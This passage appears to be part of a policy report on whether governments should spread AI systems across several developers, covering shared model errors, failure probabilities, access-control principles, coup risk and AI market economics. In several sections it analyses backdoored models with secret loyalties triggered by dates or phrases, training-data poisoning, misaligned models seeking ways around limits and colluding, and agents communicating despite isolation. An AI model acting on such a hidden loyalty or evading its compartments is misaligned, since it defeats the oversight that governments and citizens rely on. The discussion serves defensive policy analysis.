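The correlation barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, using the results of five smaller open models, so hard questions that most models get wrong probably don't explain much of the overlap. The smaller models also shared few errors with the leading ones, so adding all five to a panel of six leading models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But they were much less accurate, and the enlarged panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A ministry might get a more independent second opinion from a weaker model, but it would also get more false alarms.

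Models' errors can overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research it cites. Surprising events, which make nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction, probably account for some of the 0.77, but they affect people too. Three AI forecasts that agree may therefore give an intelligence agency or a treasury little more evidence than one.

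How alike two companies' models are seems to depend heavily on the task. Claude and Gemini errors correlated at 0.74 in the forecasting test. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' answers deviated on 62 tasks. Eight models followed almost the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini, which deviated least, correlated at only 0.12 with each other. A government would have to measure the overlap on its own work, such as tax returns or satellite images, before relying on different models to fail independently.

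Smaller models' errors can overlap just as much. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that 30 answers from different models held about as much information as 1.65 independent answers. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

Comparing models two at a time can still miss the danger that matters most here, which is all of them failing together. Suppose three models answer four questions and each gets two wrong:

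| Pattern | Model A's errors | Model B's errors | Model C's errors | Questions that all three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common error | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | Question 1 |
| Errors shared in pairs | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 | None |

In both patterns, each pair of models shares exactly one error, so their pairwise correlations are identical. Only the first pattern defeats all three.

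*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a study by a researcher at the company KAIKAKU, directly measured how often models fail together. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, gave wrong answers to 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Seventeen cases is a small number, and an error in the answer key would make every model look wrong. If the key is correct, a buyer with access to all 67 models could not have answered those 17 problems correctly by choosing among the models' answers.

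### What different developers share

None of these studies establishes why the mistakes overlap. Shared training data is an obvious candidate. prue points out that the leading models learn from overlapping internet text, and that many use variations of one neural-network design, the transformer. Changing the design may not be enough, since Goel and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that models built on an alternative, Mamba, might not be much more diverse.

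Developers also use similar methods to turn a base model into a helpful assistant. Goel and colleagues found that the rise in shared errors was stronger among models trained this way. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with one such method, the average correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Large developers use far more data and may get a different result, so this finding makes it less likely that the method alone explains the shared errors, but doesn't rule it out.

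Models also learn from text that other models have written. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a form of this called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) re-examined. In the basic experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers. Although the lists contain no reference to cats, the student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in a smaller Qwen model.

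They did not find it when the teacher and student had different base models. In the three-ministries example, the tax contractor's system could therefore pick up a hidden trait by training on harmless-looking data from the benefits contractor's system, because both started from the same model. Giving the ministries different base models should prevent this. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If that is right, the risk also depends on how the contractors fine-tune. Changing the base model or the fine-tuning method would not prevent ordinary copying, because a model can still learn another's visible mistakes by training on them.

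Researchers who learned the same methods also link models from different developers. This "apprentice effect" is one reason regulators worry about banks using similar models. A fault in shared chips or at a shared cloud company would probably stop several models from working at all, which tests that compare answers do not measure.

### How much does a small shared risk matter?

Reliability engineers use a simple formula to estimate the effect of common-cause failures. Let p be the chance that any one system fails, and β (the Greek letter beta) the fraction of that chance due to a cause that strikes all the systems at once. For three systems, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

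P = βp + ((1 − β)p)³

Here βp is the chance that the common cause strikes, and ((1 − β)p)³ is the chance that three separate failures happen to coincide.

Suppose each of the three systems has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent (β = 0), the chance that all three fail that year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001%. If 10% of the risk is shared (β = 0.1), the chance that a common cause makes all three fail is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%, and separate failures in the same year add only about 0.00007%. The total is about 0.1%, which is roughly a thousand times higher than under independence but ten times lower than the 1% for one system serving all three functions.

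These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured β for government AI. The table keeps p at 1% and changes only β.

| Shared fraction of the risk (β) | Chance that all three fail | Compared with one shared system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001% | 10,000 times lower |
| 1% | 0.01% | About 100 times lower |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10 times lower |
| 60% | 0.6% | 1.7 times lower |
| 100% | 1% | The same |

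The 60% row roughly matches the overlap in errors between the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, assuming the third model also makes the errors the other two share. If government systems failed in the same way, separation would prevent fewer than half of the joint failures. But picking the wrong one of two answers is very different from a tax system breaking down, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

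Adding more developers does little to prevent joint failure once some of the risk is shared. With β at 10%, the chance that every system fails stays at about 0.1% whether there are three systems or ten. Halving β would halve that chance. A government that wants to avoid joint failure would therefore do better with two models that make different mistakes than with six similar models from different companies.

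### Failures that these tests do not measure

All of these experiments gave every system the same question, whereas the army, the tax office and a payment system mostly work on different ones, so a weakness their models share would not usually make them fail together. Shared errors matter most when one model checks another, or when one event affects several functions. For example, a false report that a neighbouring country had attacked might reach military planners, the treasury and the border agency within an hour, and models that misread it in the same way could lead all three towards the same mistake.

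The tests also record only single answers from working models, so they don't cover agents that act for weeks or show what happens when a developer goes bankrupt or a government bans it.

Most importantly, the error correlations do not measure deliberate failures. Using different developers could help more than the correlations suggest, because a secret loyalty is harder to plant in several companies' models than in one. But an intelligence service could place people in several companies, or publish text designed to corrupt any model that trains on it.

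A plotter who plants a fault can also choose when to use it, and may need to control only one function. For this kind of failure, β depends on how many developers the plotter can reach. Companies' security and staff vetting affect that number far more than their models' scores on mathematics problems do.

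## Which failures would separation contain, and which would it not?

Using different developers for different functions would confine an outage at one company to the functions that company serves, and would make a secret loyalty harder to spread. Compartments, which limit what a system may read, change and contact, would stop many faults from spreading between ministries even if every ministry used the same model. Neither measure would do much against a leader who can command all the systems. Much of this reasoning comes from computer security, where engineers divided access among people and programs decades before governments bought AI.

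### Rules for dividing access

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One is least privilege, the rule of minimum access that the Singapore Consensus now recommends for AI agents. A system that assesses housing benefit may need to read an applicant's declared income, but it doesn't need the rest of the tax return or permission to change the return. Restricting access limits the damage from a mistake and shortens an investigation. If a pension goes to a stranger and only two systems can change the bank details on pension records, investigators have two systems to examine.

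Another of the eight principles, least common mechanism, is closer to the argument for separate models. Designers following it minimise anything that several users share and all depend on. A shared part can carry information from one user to another, and it has to satisfy every user, which is harder than satisfying one. If the treasury has its own model and comes to distrust it, the treasury can replace it without asking anyone. If the treasury shares a system with the army, both have to agree on a replacement. Saltzer and Schroeder meant their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a government might review a shared model carefully and still decide to keep it.

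Separation of duty divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone. David Clark and David Wilson made it central to their 1987 account of commercial security, which put preventing fraud and error ahead of keeping secrets. In a purchasing office, one clerk orders the goods, another records the delivery and a third approves the invoice. A clerk who wanted to pay a friend for goods that never arrived would need a colleague's help. Three AI agents could divide the work the same way, but if they all ran on the same base model, a forged delivery note that fooled one might fool the others.

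*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a rule from finance. A market analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans may not see a rival's, but may still work for a bank, because the bank doesn't compete with the oil company. The analyst can choose any client at first, and each choice rules out that client's competitors. In the United Kingdom, the Stock Exchange's version of this rule had the force of law.

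A government could apply the rule to developers by treating defence, finance and administration as if they were competitors. A developer could bid for any of the three, and its first contract would bar it from the other two. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest group of competitors, so a government that separated three functions this way would need at least three developers.

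A strict separation rule would make some outages harder to repair. When an analyst falls ill, the manager can't pass the work to a colleague without knowing which files that colleague has already seen. Similarly, if the tax office's developer went bankrupt, the tax office could not use the army's developer without breaking the rule.

The analogy is limited because a Chinese Wall controls what people know. A developer that delivers a model and never sees the ministry's data learns nothing that could create a conflict of interest. The only reason to keep that developer out of a second ministry would be that its model might have a fault or a loyalty.

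### Outages and honest errors

Suppose the developer that supplies the social affairs ministry shuts down its servers. If defence and finance use other companies, only benefit claims stop, as long as the companies don't all rent computers from the same cloud provider.

Compartments don't help with outages and can cause their own. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in the rules then usually locks somebody out, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake under the opposite approach can let an intruder in unnoticed. Refusing by default is sensible for military secrets, but a benefits system that wrongly refuses access has failed a family waiting for a payment. Restarting a service takes redundancy, which neither separation nor compartments provide.

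A claims system might make an honest error, such as misreading a new rule and rejecting everyone with a foreign pension. If the tax office used another developer's model, it might avoid the same mistake, although models from different companies share many errors. In the claims office, limiting how many claims the system can refuse each day without a caseworker's approval would reduce the harm, whichever company built the model.

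Errors also spread through shared data. If the claims system wrongly marks a man as dead in the population register, the tax office closes his file and his bank freezes his account, whoever built their systems. Letting the claims system read the register but not change it would prevent this.

Brewer and Nash describe a similar way for secrets to leak. Suppose one analyst may read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and a second may read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's file, the second can read them there, although neither has opened a forbidden file. To prevent this, their model bars anyone who can read one company's confidential information from writing to another company's file.

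The army's planning system might hold the date on which reservists will be called up. If it recorded their future absence in a register that the benefits system reads, it would reveal that date. Restricting what the planning system can write to the register would prevent this, but buying the two systems from different developers would not.

### Stolen, tampered and disloyal models

A thief who steals a developer's weights can rehearse attacks on every ministry that uses the model. If each ministry has a different developer, one theft helps against only one of them, although there are then three companies to steal from. The stolen copy doesn't include the ministry's files or permissions, so the thief still has to get a request into the real system, and compartments limit that system to its own part of the government. Nobody can force the thief to return the weights, so the ministry may have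 to assume from then on that attackers know its model's weaknesses.

Tampering is different because the ministry itself uses the altered model. Using separate developers would probably confine the damage to one function, and narrow permissions would limit what the altered model could change. Neither measure would reveal the tampering, and Forethought recommends digital fingerprints to detect it.

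A secret loyalty is harder to contain. A ministry that runs a developer's model faces the problem Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement, which is how to let a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release them. Running the model on the ministry's own servers without an outside connection makes it much harder for the model to report to its hidden patron. But the patron may not need a private channel to signal the model. It could be trained to act on a certain date, or when a certain phrase appears in a speech that officials ask it to summarise.

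Least privilege also can't remove the access that a job requires. A benefits model doesn't need to move soldiers, so a government can deny it that power without hampering its work. But a drone's software has to be able to fire, and a payment system has to be able to stop transfers. Compartments therefore protect the other functions from a disloyal military model much better than they protect the country from its own drones. Separate developers help more here, because a plotter who wanted all three functions would have to reach several companies.

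A misaligned model may look for ways around its limits, which an ordinary faulty program does not do. Using different developers makes it less likely that models in several ministries have the same unintended aim, and Drexler argues that differences between systems make collusion harder. Compartments restrict what each model can reach and contact, as long as the barriers work. In 2026, AI agents communicated even though testers had meant to isolate them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

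Goujon's design for authorising agents' acts guarantees only that every act the system lets through carries a valid authorisation. This guarantee holds only if a correctly working checkpoint stands on every path by which an agent can act, nobody has stolen the digital keys, and the act carried out is identical to the one approved. An old connection that engineers forgot to close would break the first condition.

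The table sets these failures beside the one in which a leader gives an illegitimate order.

| Failure | What separating developers does | What compartments do | What neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Stops one function instead of three | Nothing, and faulty rules can block work | Restore the service |
| Honest error | Confines it to one function, unless the models share the mistake | Keep it out of other ministries' records | Correct decisions already made |
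| Stolen model | Limits the thief's rehearsals to one function, but adds companies to rob | Keep ministry files and permissions out of the thief's reach | Recover the weights |
| Tampered model | Confines it to one function | Limit what the altered model can change | Reveal the tampering |
| Secret loyalty | Forces a plotter to reach several companies | Limit the model's reach outside its own job | Remove the powers its job requires |
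| Misaligned model | Makes a shared aim and collusion less likely | Restrict access and contact, if the barriers hold | Change the model's aims |
| Illegitimate order from the top | Little, if every model obeys the same leader | Little, if the leader can change the permissions | Give someone the authority and the motive to refuse |

### How many functions would a plotter need?

Separation has a drawback that the table leaves out, which is that three developers give a plotter three chances to compromise one. Suppose each developer independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, meaning that somebody gains hidden control of its models. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%. The chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.03%, which combines 0.0297% for exactly two (3 × 0.01² × 0.99) and 0.0001% for all three (0.01³).

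If one developer serves all three functions, the chance is 1% in every case, because whoever controls that developer controls everything.

| What the plotter needs | One developer for all three functions | A different developer for each function |
|---|---|---|
| Any one function | 1% | 2.97% |
| The military in particular | 1% | 1% |
| The military and at least one other | 1% | 0.02% |
| Any two functions | 1% | 0.03% |
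| All three functions | 1% | 0.0001% |

Separation makes a takeover about 33 times less likely if the plotter needs two functions, and about three times more likely if any one will do. A government that can't tell which case it faces can work out where the two balance. If q is the chance that any one function is enough, and the plotter otherwise needs two, the risk with three developers is about

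2.97% × q + 0.03% × (1 − q)

This is less than 1% as long as q is below about one third.

The assumption of equal, independent risks favors separation. If a tenth of each developer's risk came from a cause common to all three, the chance that at least two were compromised would rise from 0.03% to about 0.12%. A country might also have to accept a less secure company as its third developer. If that company had a 3% chance of being compromised and the other two stayed at 1%, at least one would be compromised 4.9% of the time and at least two 0.07%. In both examples separation still helps a great deal if the plotter needs several functions, but the less secure company makes separation even more harmful if the plotter needs only one.

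The military is the function most likely to be enough by itself for a coup. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and none requires control of the treasury or the tax office. Three exploit AI that the army already uses, through a flawed command structure, a secret loyalty or a vulnerability to hackers. In the fourth, a company with a large robot workforce secretly builds its own weapons, which a rule about which models the government buys would not prevent.

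If only the military matters, separating it from the other functions leaves the risk at 1%. The risk rises to 2.97% if a government divides the military among three developers and a third of the force is enough for a coup. If the plotter needs two thirds, the risk falls to 0.03%. A few battalions have been enough for some past coups, so a third of the force could well be enough too.

A plotter more clearly needs several functions to keep power than to seize it, because officials can refuse to pay the troops or run the ministries. But if AI did that work, and the treasury's model followed orders from whoever held the finance ministry, a general who took the capital could have it pay the army without compromising its developer.

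Control of finance or administration alone seems much less likely to be enough for a coup. Someone who controlled the payment system could freeze accounts, blackmail ministers and cause a panic, but the army would still obey the lawful government, and staff could eventually disconnect the system. The "any one function" row therefore probably understates the benefit of separation against a coup. The "any two" row probably overstates it, because control of a heavily automated army alone might be enough at least to seize power. On these assumptions, separation by function would rarely make a coup more likely, but it might not reduce the risk by much.

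The first row matters more for harm short of a coup. A plotter who secretly controlled just one function, such as the tax system, could leak returns or target a rival company. With three developers, such incidents would be nearly three times as likely, though each would be smaller.

Compartments also affect how many functions a plotter needs to control. Suppose the administrative system can issue identity documents, and military bases admit anyone whose documents the register confirms. A plotter who controlled the administrative function would then have a way into the military. If bases instead checked their own staff lists, which no civilian system could change, the plotter would have to compromise the military as well.

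### Several models under one leader

These calculations concern a plotter who must corrupt a developer, but a head of government may already have the authority to command every system. Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for the person or other entity to which a computer system grants access. Systems in different ministries share a principal if they all accept orders from the same person, directly or through officials whom that person can replace.

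Suppose a president wants to break up an opposition party. Officials order the tax agency's model to audit 300 of the party's donors, the finance ministry's model to freeze their accounts during the audits, and the army's planning system to surround the hall where the party is meeting. Three companies built the models, the databases are separate, and every order comes through the proper channel. The systems are working as designed, and each may have no information beyond a plausible request from an authorised official.

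Brewer and Nash found a version of this mistake in computer access rules. A rule that stops an analyst from reading two rival companies' files has to apply to the analyst as a person. If the computer treated each combination of person and program as a separate user, the analyst could read both companies' files by opening them in different programs. A separation rule that only requires different AI models has the same weakness, because the president can direct both the army and the tax agency even if they use different software.

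Limits on the president's access are only as strong as the limits on changing them. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user, O'Hara, who isn't supposed to open a certain file. Checking O'Hara's own permissions isn't enough, because O'Hara might be able to change them, or change who may change them, and so on. Suppose the law bars the president from reading individual tax returns, and an official at the tax agency controls access to them. If the president can replace that official with a friend, the friend could give the president access.

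Using different developers could still provide some check if their contracts or training gave the models different limits, because one model might refuse an order that another would carry out. Forethought counted terms of service among the safeguards that a power-seeking government could not remove by itself. But the US Department of War avoided Anthropic's terms without rewriting them, by buying from companies that accepted the department's terms.

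The remaining factor is how each model behaves when an order looks illegal. Suppose each of the three models would carry out such an order 70% of the time, independently of the others. All three would then obey about 34% of the time, so differences in training would give some protection. But a leader can reword an order and try again. A human officer who has refused once will probably remember why, while a model that keeps no memory of the first attempt won't become suspicious. Forethought also expects leaders to use AI to write justifications that persuade military systems to go along with a coup.

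Forethought suggests some limits that would apply no matter who gave the orders. Government AI could be trained to follow only orders that match its institution's official purpose, and to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. A more speculative rule would bar fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, leaving any domestic uprising to human soldiers. That rule wouldn't depend on a model's reading of constitutional law. But it would still allow the weapons to be used at home against foreign invaders, so a leader could try to evade it by describing protesters as foreign fighters.

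Somebody also has to interpret such rules in doubtful cases. Forethought warns that if every government system deferred to one committee's interpretation, the committee could stage a coup. Such a committee would be another common principal, which is one more reason to put some systems under a court or the legislature's auditors.

Separate systems may still slow down a leader who hasn't planned far ahead. Forethought thinks many people who might seize power would act only if they found themselves with an easy chance. If a different contractor runs each of three ministries' systems, a president who wants to give all three systems new instructions has to involve three sets of engineers, any of whom could warn a journalist or a judge. If one contractor's platform connects all three, one engineer might be able to make the change.

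## Why do general AI systems spread across functions?

General AI systems spread across functions because training a base model is expensive and adapting it to another job is cheap. Once a developer has trained a model, it can sell the same one to an army, a bank and a tax office. Economists call the saving from producing several things together an economy of scope. This saving is very large for developers but much smaller for governments that buy the models, because several developers already sell competing models worldwide.

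### How large are the savings?

The economists John Panzar and Robert Willig introduced the term in the 1970s. For two products, a and b, the usual measure is

S = [C(a) + C(b) − C(a,b)] / C(a,b)

Here C(a) and C(b) are the costs of making each product alone, and C(a,b) is the cost of making both together. Suppose it costs an airline $100,000 to fly passengers on a route, $80,000 to fly freight, and $120,000 to carry both on one plane. S is then 60,000 / 120,000, or 0.5, so separate flights would cost 50% more. If S is negative, separate production is cheaper.

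For three or more products, Mintz's *A Note on Multiproduct Economies of Scale and Economies of Scope* subtracts the cost of making them all together from the total cost of making each one alone. Suppose an AI system built from scratch for one function costs $1,000 billion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each function. These invented figures are far above what any model costs today.

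| Arrangement | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One general model for all three functions | $999bn + 3 × $1bn | $1,002bn |
| One general model for finance and administration, and a separate system for defence | $999bn + 2 × $1bn + $1,000bn | $2,001bn |
| Three separate systems | 3 × $1,000bn | $3,000bn |

S for the three functions is (3,000 − 1,002) / 1,002, or about 2, so building separate systems costs about three times as much as building one shared system. Mintz also measures what a producer saves by adding one product to the others. That measure is about 1 here, so separating only the military system would about double the total cost.

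Making all products together can cost more than combining only some of them, even when it costs less than making each one separately. Mintz notes that a firm's managers may handle some product lines badly, so the firm does better to leave one out. In his numerical example, when output is small, making three products together costs 2.63, while making two together and one apart costs 2.67. When the output of each product doubles, the full combination costs 7 and the partial one 4.67. A government could face a similar problem if putting the army on a shared system forced every benefits office to follow military secrecy rules.

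In ordinary industry, sharing inputs across products brings only modest savings. Koh and Raval (2025), in *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs*, used 1970s surveys of more than 400 large American manufacturers, which recorded how much each firm spent on equipment and management that served several product lines. They estimated that halving these shared inputs would lower the average firm's revenue by only 3.4%, or 4% for firms with ten or more lines. One reason is that firms can partly replace shared inputs with dedicated ones. For example, a factory with a smaller head office can hire more managers for each product. AI is an unusually strong case of economies of scope because nearly all of a system's ability comes from the original training, so a contractor that loses access to a base model has much less to fall back on.

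### Who pays for the training?

The $3,000 billion cost is based on training a new model for each function. A government can avoid that training by assigning defence to one existing developer, finance to another and administration to a third.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide a base model's costs into three parts: training, a smaller fixed cost for fine-tuning the model to each use, and a low running cost for each answer. Developers recover the training cost from customers worldwide. A government pays its share through the price of each answer, so it pays about the same whether it sends all its questions to one company or divides them among three.

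In the example, the government spends $3 billion adapting models whether it uses one developer or three, but with three it has more companies to check. If each security review costs $0.2 billion, the government spends $3.2 billion in total with one developer and $3.6 billion with three, and S drops from about 2 to about 0.13. The true value of S would be somewhat higher, because ministries that share a model can also share instructions, tests and staff training.

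This calculation fails for a government that insists on domestic models when its own companies have not built any. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that spending on computing for frontier models had grown about 3.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, training one model would cost roughly $350 billion in 2030. Bengio and colleagues estimate a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system, which suggests that costs have risen more slowly since 2023, though their estimate and the one for Gemini Ultra may not include the same things. Even at today's prices, few governments would pay for three base models of their own.

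It also fails if the rule requires more developers than the market can support. If a government wanted six independent developers and the market supported only four, the government would have to pay most of the other two's training costs, either directly or through very high prices.

### How far behind would the other models be?

Separation could also reduce quality, because only one model can be the best at any time. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

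The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 2 points every seven weeks. If three developers took seven-week turns in the lead, each would fall about 4 points behind during the fourteen weeks before it led again. Real developers do not take turns so regularly, and one of the three may never catch up, but this gives a rough idea of how far behind a ministry could fall if its assigned developer were a normal competitor rather than one that always trails.

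Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make it possible to use models from more developers without depending on their servers. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by 8 points on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was slightly smaller. The gap looks wider in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compares the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with that of closed models from earlier in the year, and also covers a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

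| What Epoch AI compared | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|
| General capability, earlier estimate | 3 months, or 7 points |
| General capability since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

The estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four months may be too low. At 14 points a year, the frontier needs almost seven months to rise 8 points, though it moves in jumps, so the two measures need not agree. According to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. The post adds that private tests might exaggerate the gap because they often use open models hosted by outside companies, which may run them less well. A government should probably expect an open-weight model to be between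 four and eight months behind.

How much this matters depends on the job. A benefits office that uses January's best model in June can still summarise claims well, and its staff may not notice the difference. A team defending a payment network against hackers who have June's best model could be in serious trouble. Buying procedures can also cause longer delays than the choice of developer. Getting a new company's products onto the Pentagon's classified networks has taken 18 months or longer, several times the open-weight lag.

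Using different developers could improve quality if their models are good at different things. The army might get the best model for analysing images and the treasury the best one for forecasting. But if the same model is best at both, a strict rule requiring different developers forces one of them to take its second choice.

### Specialised models against general ones

A government could avoid sharing a base model by buying systems trained only for their own function, but a general model may perform better. In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained BloombergGPT on a mixture of its own archive and general text. GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, did better on several tests, including judging whether financial news was good or bad and answering questions about company accounts.

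Specialised training can still make a model cheaper to run. In 2025 Google released MedGemma, an open-weight model trained further for medicine. Google reported that the larger version came within about three percentage points of DeepSeek R1, a far bigger general model, on a set of medical exam questions, at roughly a tenth of the running cost. A hospital that processes thousands of records a day might reasonably prefer the smaller model.

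Google built MedGemma, its medical model, on Gemma, one of its general models, so MedGemma is not evidence that specialised systems avoid shared faults. Much of what suppliers now sell as specialised is also built on general models. Claude Gov came from the same developer whose ordinary models served civilian agencies.

Buyers' choices also support this. JPMorgan Chase and Deutsche Bank hold large amounts of financial data, yet they built tools on general models instead of training their own from scratch. This is weaker evidence than a test, because the banks may have chosen what was easiest to buy, but it suggests that their data is more valuable for adapting a model than for training one. Korinek and Vipra make this point about business generally. A manufacturer, for example, can fine-tune a general model on years of records from its machines and gain an advantage that the developer does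 not have.

Training a model from scratch still makes sense where the data has little to do with text, as in some radar and fraud-detection systems. For the broad range of office work done in most ministries, adapting a general model has been the better choice.

### Will several developers survive?

Keeping AI systems separate is cheap only while several good developers compete, and economists disagree about how long that will last. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most advanced models to end up with only a few companies. GPT-4 was then far ahead. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft's, which also ran on GPT-4, for 30%, and Google's for 7%.

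By November 2024 the market had changed, and Korinek and Vipra described "fierce competition". Sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a ranking based on users' preferences. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was first, but according to the ranking, a user had only a 58% chance of preferring its answer to that of Claude, which was fourth. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

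Earlier digital markets followed the same pattern before they became concentrated. Many companies entered, lost money for years and then left, after which one or a few survivors could charge high prices. Korinek and Vipra see reasons why AI might follow. Users are slow to switch suppliers, and records of what they ask can help improve the next model. The most important reason is that training costs are rising. If developers together earned $60 billion a year after paying their running costs, and a competitive model cost $10 billion a year to develop, the market could support six of them. If earnings rose to $150 billion and the cost to $50 billion, it could support three. These amounts are made up, but the number of developers the market can support falls whenever development costs grow faster than earnings. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would grow faster.

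They also describe a feedback loop peculiar to AI, in which a developer uses its better models to write code and run research, and so reaches the next model sooner than its rivals. If this effect were strong, the leader would pull further ahead each year. The 17 changes of lead since February 2024 are evidence that it has not been that strong so far, at least among models the public can use, since the count leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. Data may not protect the leader much either, because each additional set of user records helps less than the last, which can let smaller companies catch up.

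*AI monopolies*, a research summary in *Economic Policy*, says that if only one or two AI providers survive, they could control a large part of the economy and become powerful enough to shape their own regulation. Having only two developers left would already be a serious problem for a separation rule, because a government would have to let one company serve two of the three functions or use an open-weight model for one of them.

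Governments could use their spending to keep a third developer in business, much as the Pentagon once required two plants for each critical component. But government contracts are a small part of the largest developers' sales, so this would probably help a smaller company more than it would change the market.

AI developers are also less separate than they appear, because they share investors. Korinek and Vipra's list from late 2024 includes Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, among Anthropic's investors. Microsoft and Nvidia had both invested in OpenAI and Mistral. A minority investor usually cannot change a model, so shared ownership matters less for secret loyalties than for prices and whether the companies keep competing. But a government that gave Gemini to one ministry and Claude to another would be buying from two companies with a shared financial interest.

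### Suppliers that own several layers

Vertical integration, in which one company owns both the model and the product built on it, gives that company further reasons to spread one model widely. It can benefit customers, because a separate developer and integrator would each add a profit margin, while an integrated company needs to add only one. It can also shut out competitors. A cloud company with its own model could charge rival developers more for computing, or an office software company could make rival models awkward to use inside its programs.

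*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* analyses this trade-off for a developer that merges with the company deploying its model. Because the merged company no longer pays itself a licence fee, it puts more effort into adapting the model, and it carries that experience into the next period. But it can no longer switch to a newcomer's model, even one that would cost less to adapt. The paper gives the example of Databricks, a data and AI company that bought the model-training company MosaicML in July 2023. A ministry would get a better product in the first years but find it harder to move later. In the three-ministries example, a developer that bought all three contractors would have a strong incentive to keep its own model in all three products.

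General AI models already spread through office software. Google and Microsoft have put them into their email and word-processing programs. A tax office with a contract for these programs may receive a model without comparing it with others. If the office wants a different developer's model, it pays for a second product that does much of the same work.

Government-wide discounts have a more mixed effect. OpenAI's and Anthropic's offers of $1 a year to US agencies made it nearly free to try both companies' models, so price gave an agency no reason to choose only one. Korinek and Vipra warn that flat subscription fees discourage customers from using several providers, since a second subscription costs the same however little the customer uses it. The newer federal contracts avoid that problem by charging for use. Agencies are drawn towards one model because their staff have learned it and built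 tools around it, as the health department's return to Claude showed.

Some economists would treat leading models as public utilities. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring developers to serve similar customers on similar terms, as American electricity law does. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, lists the lack of such "common carrier" rules as one reason technology firms are large. These rules would help independent contractors compete with a developer's own products. But they would conflict with separation by function, because a developer with a duty to serve every customer could not be barred from serving the army on the grounds that it already serves the tax office.

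### Rivalry between countries

Armed forces have the strongest reason to want the best model available. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the top of its index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. If the US Army used an open-weight model that was four to eight months behind, it would give up most or all of that average lead. Supplies, training and the quality of targeting data may matter more in battle than a model's index score, but a general who expected a war would still be reluctant to accept the older model.

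But this is an argument for giving the army first choice, and a separation rule can do that. The civilian ministries would choose from the remaining developers, and a four-month delay would rarely hurt them. The harder problem is that the best developer keeps changing. Suppose the army uses developer A, the treasury B and the administration C. Seven weeks later B releases the best model, and the army wants it. Under a strict rule the army would have to wait until A caught up or swap developers with the treasury, which would mean adapting and testing two systems again. A rule that let the army buy from anyone and restricted only the other ministries would be cheaper, but it would allow one company's model into two functions whenever the army chose the treasury's supplier.

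Rivalry can also lead civilian institutions to adopt the best model. A government in a long contest with another country may see tax collection, industrial policy and research as part of its strength and argue that every ministry should use the best model. Banks face the same pressure from each other, because a bank with slower fraud checks or worse credit decisions loses money to its competitors. If every institution follows this reasoning at the same time, they all end up with the same model without anyone planning it.

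The leading model changes often, which weakens the pressure to use it. A ministry that always wanted the best model would have had to switch about every seven weeks, and adapting and testing a new one can take longer than that. Most institutions will therefore keep a good model for a year or more, whichever one they started with. They will choose different models if they start at different times or have different priorities, but the same one if they all buy through one catalogue in the same month.

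### What pulls the other way

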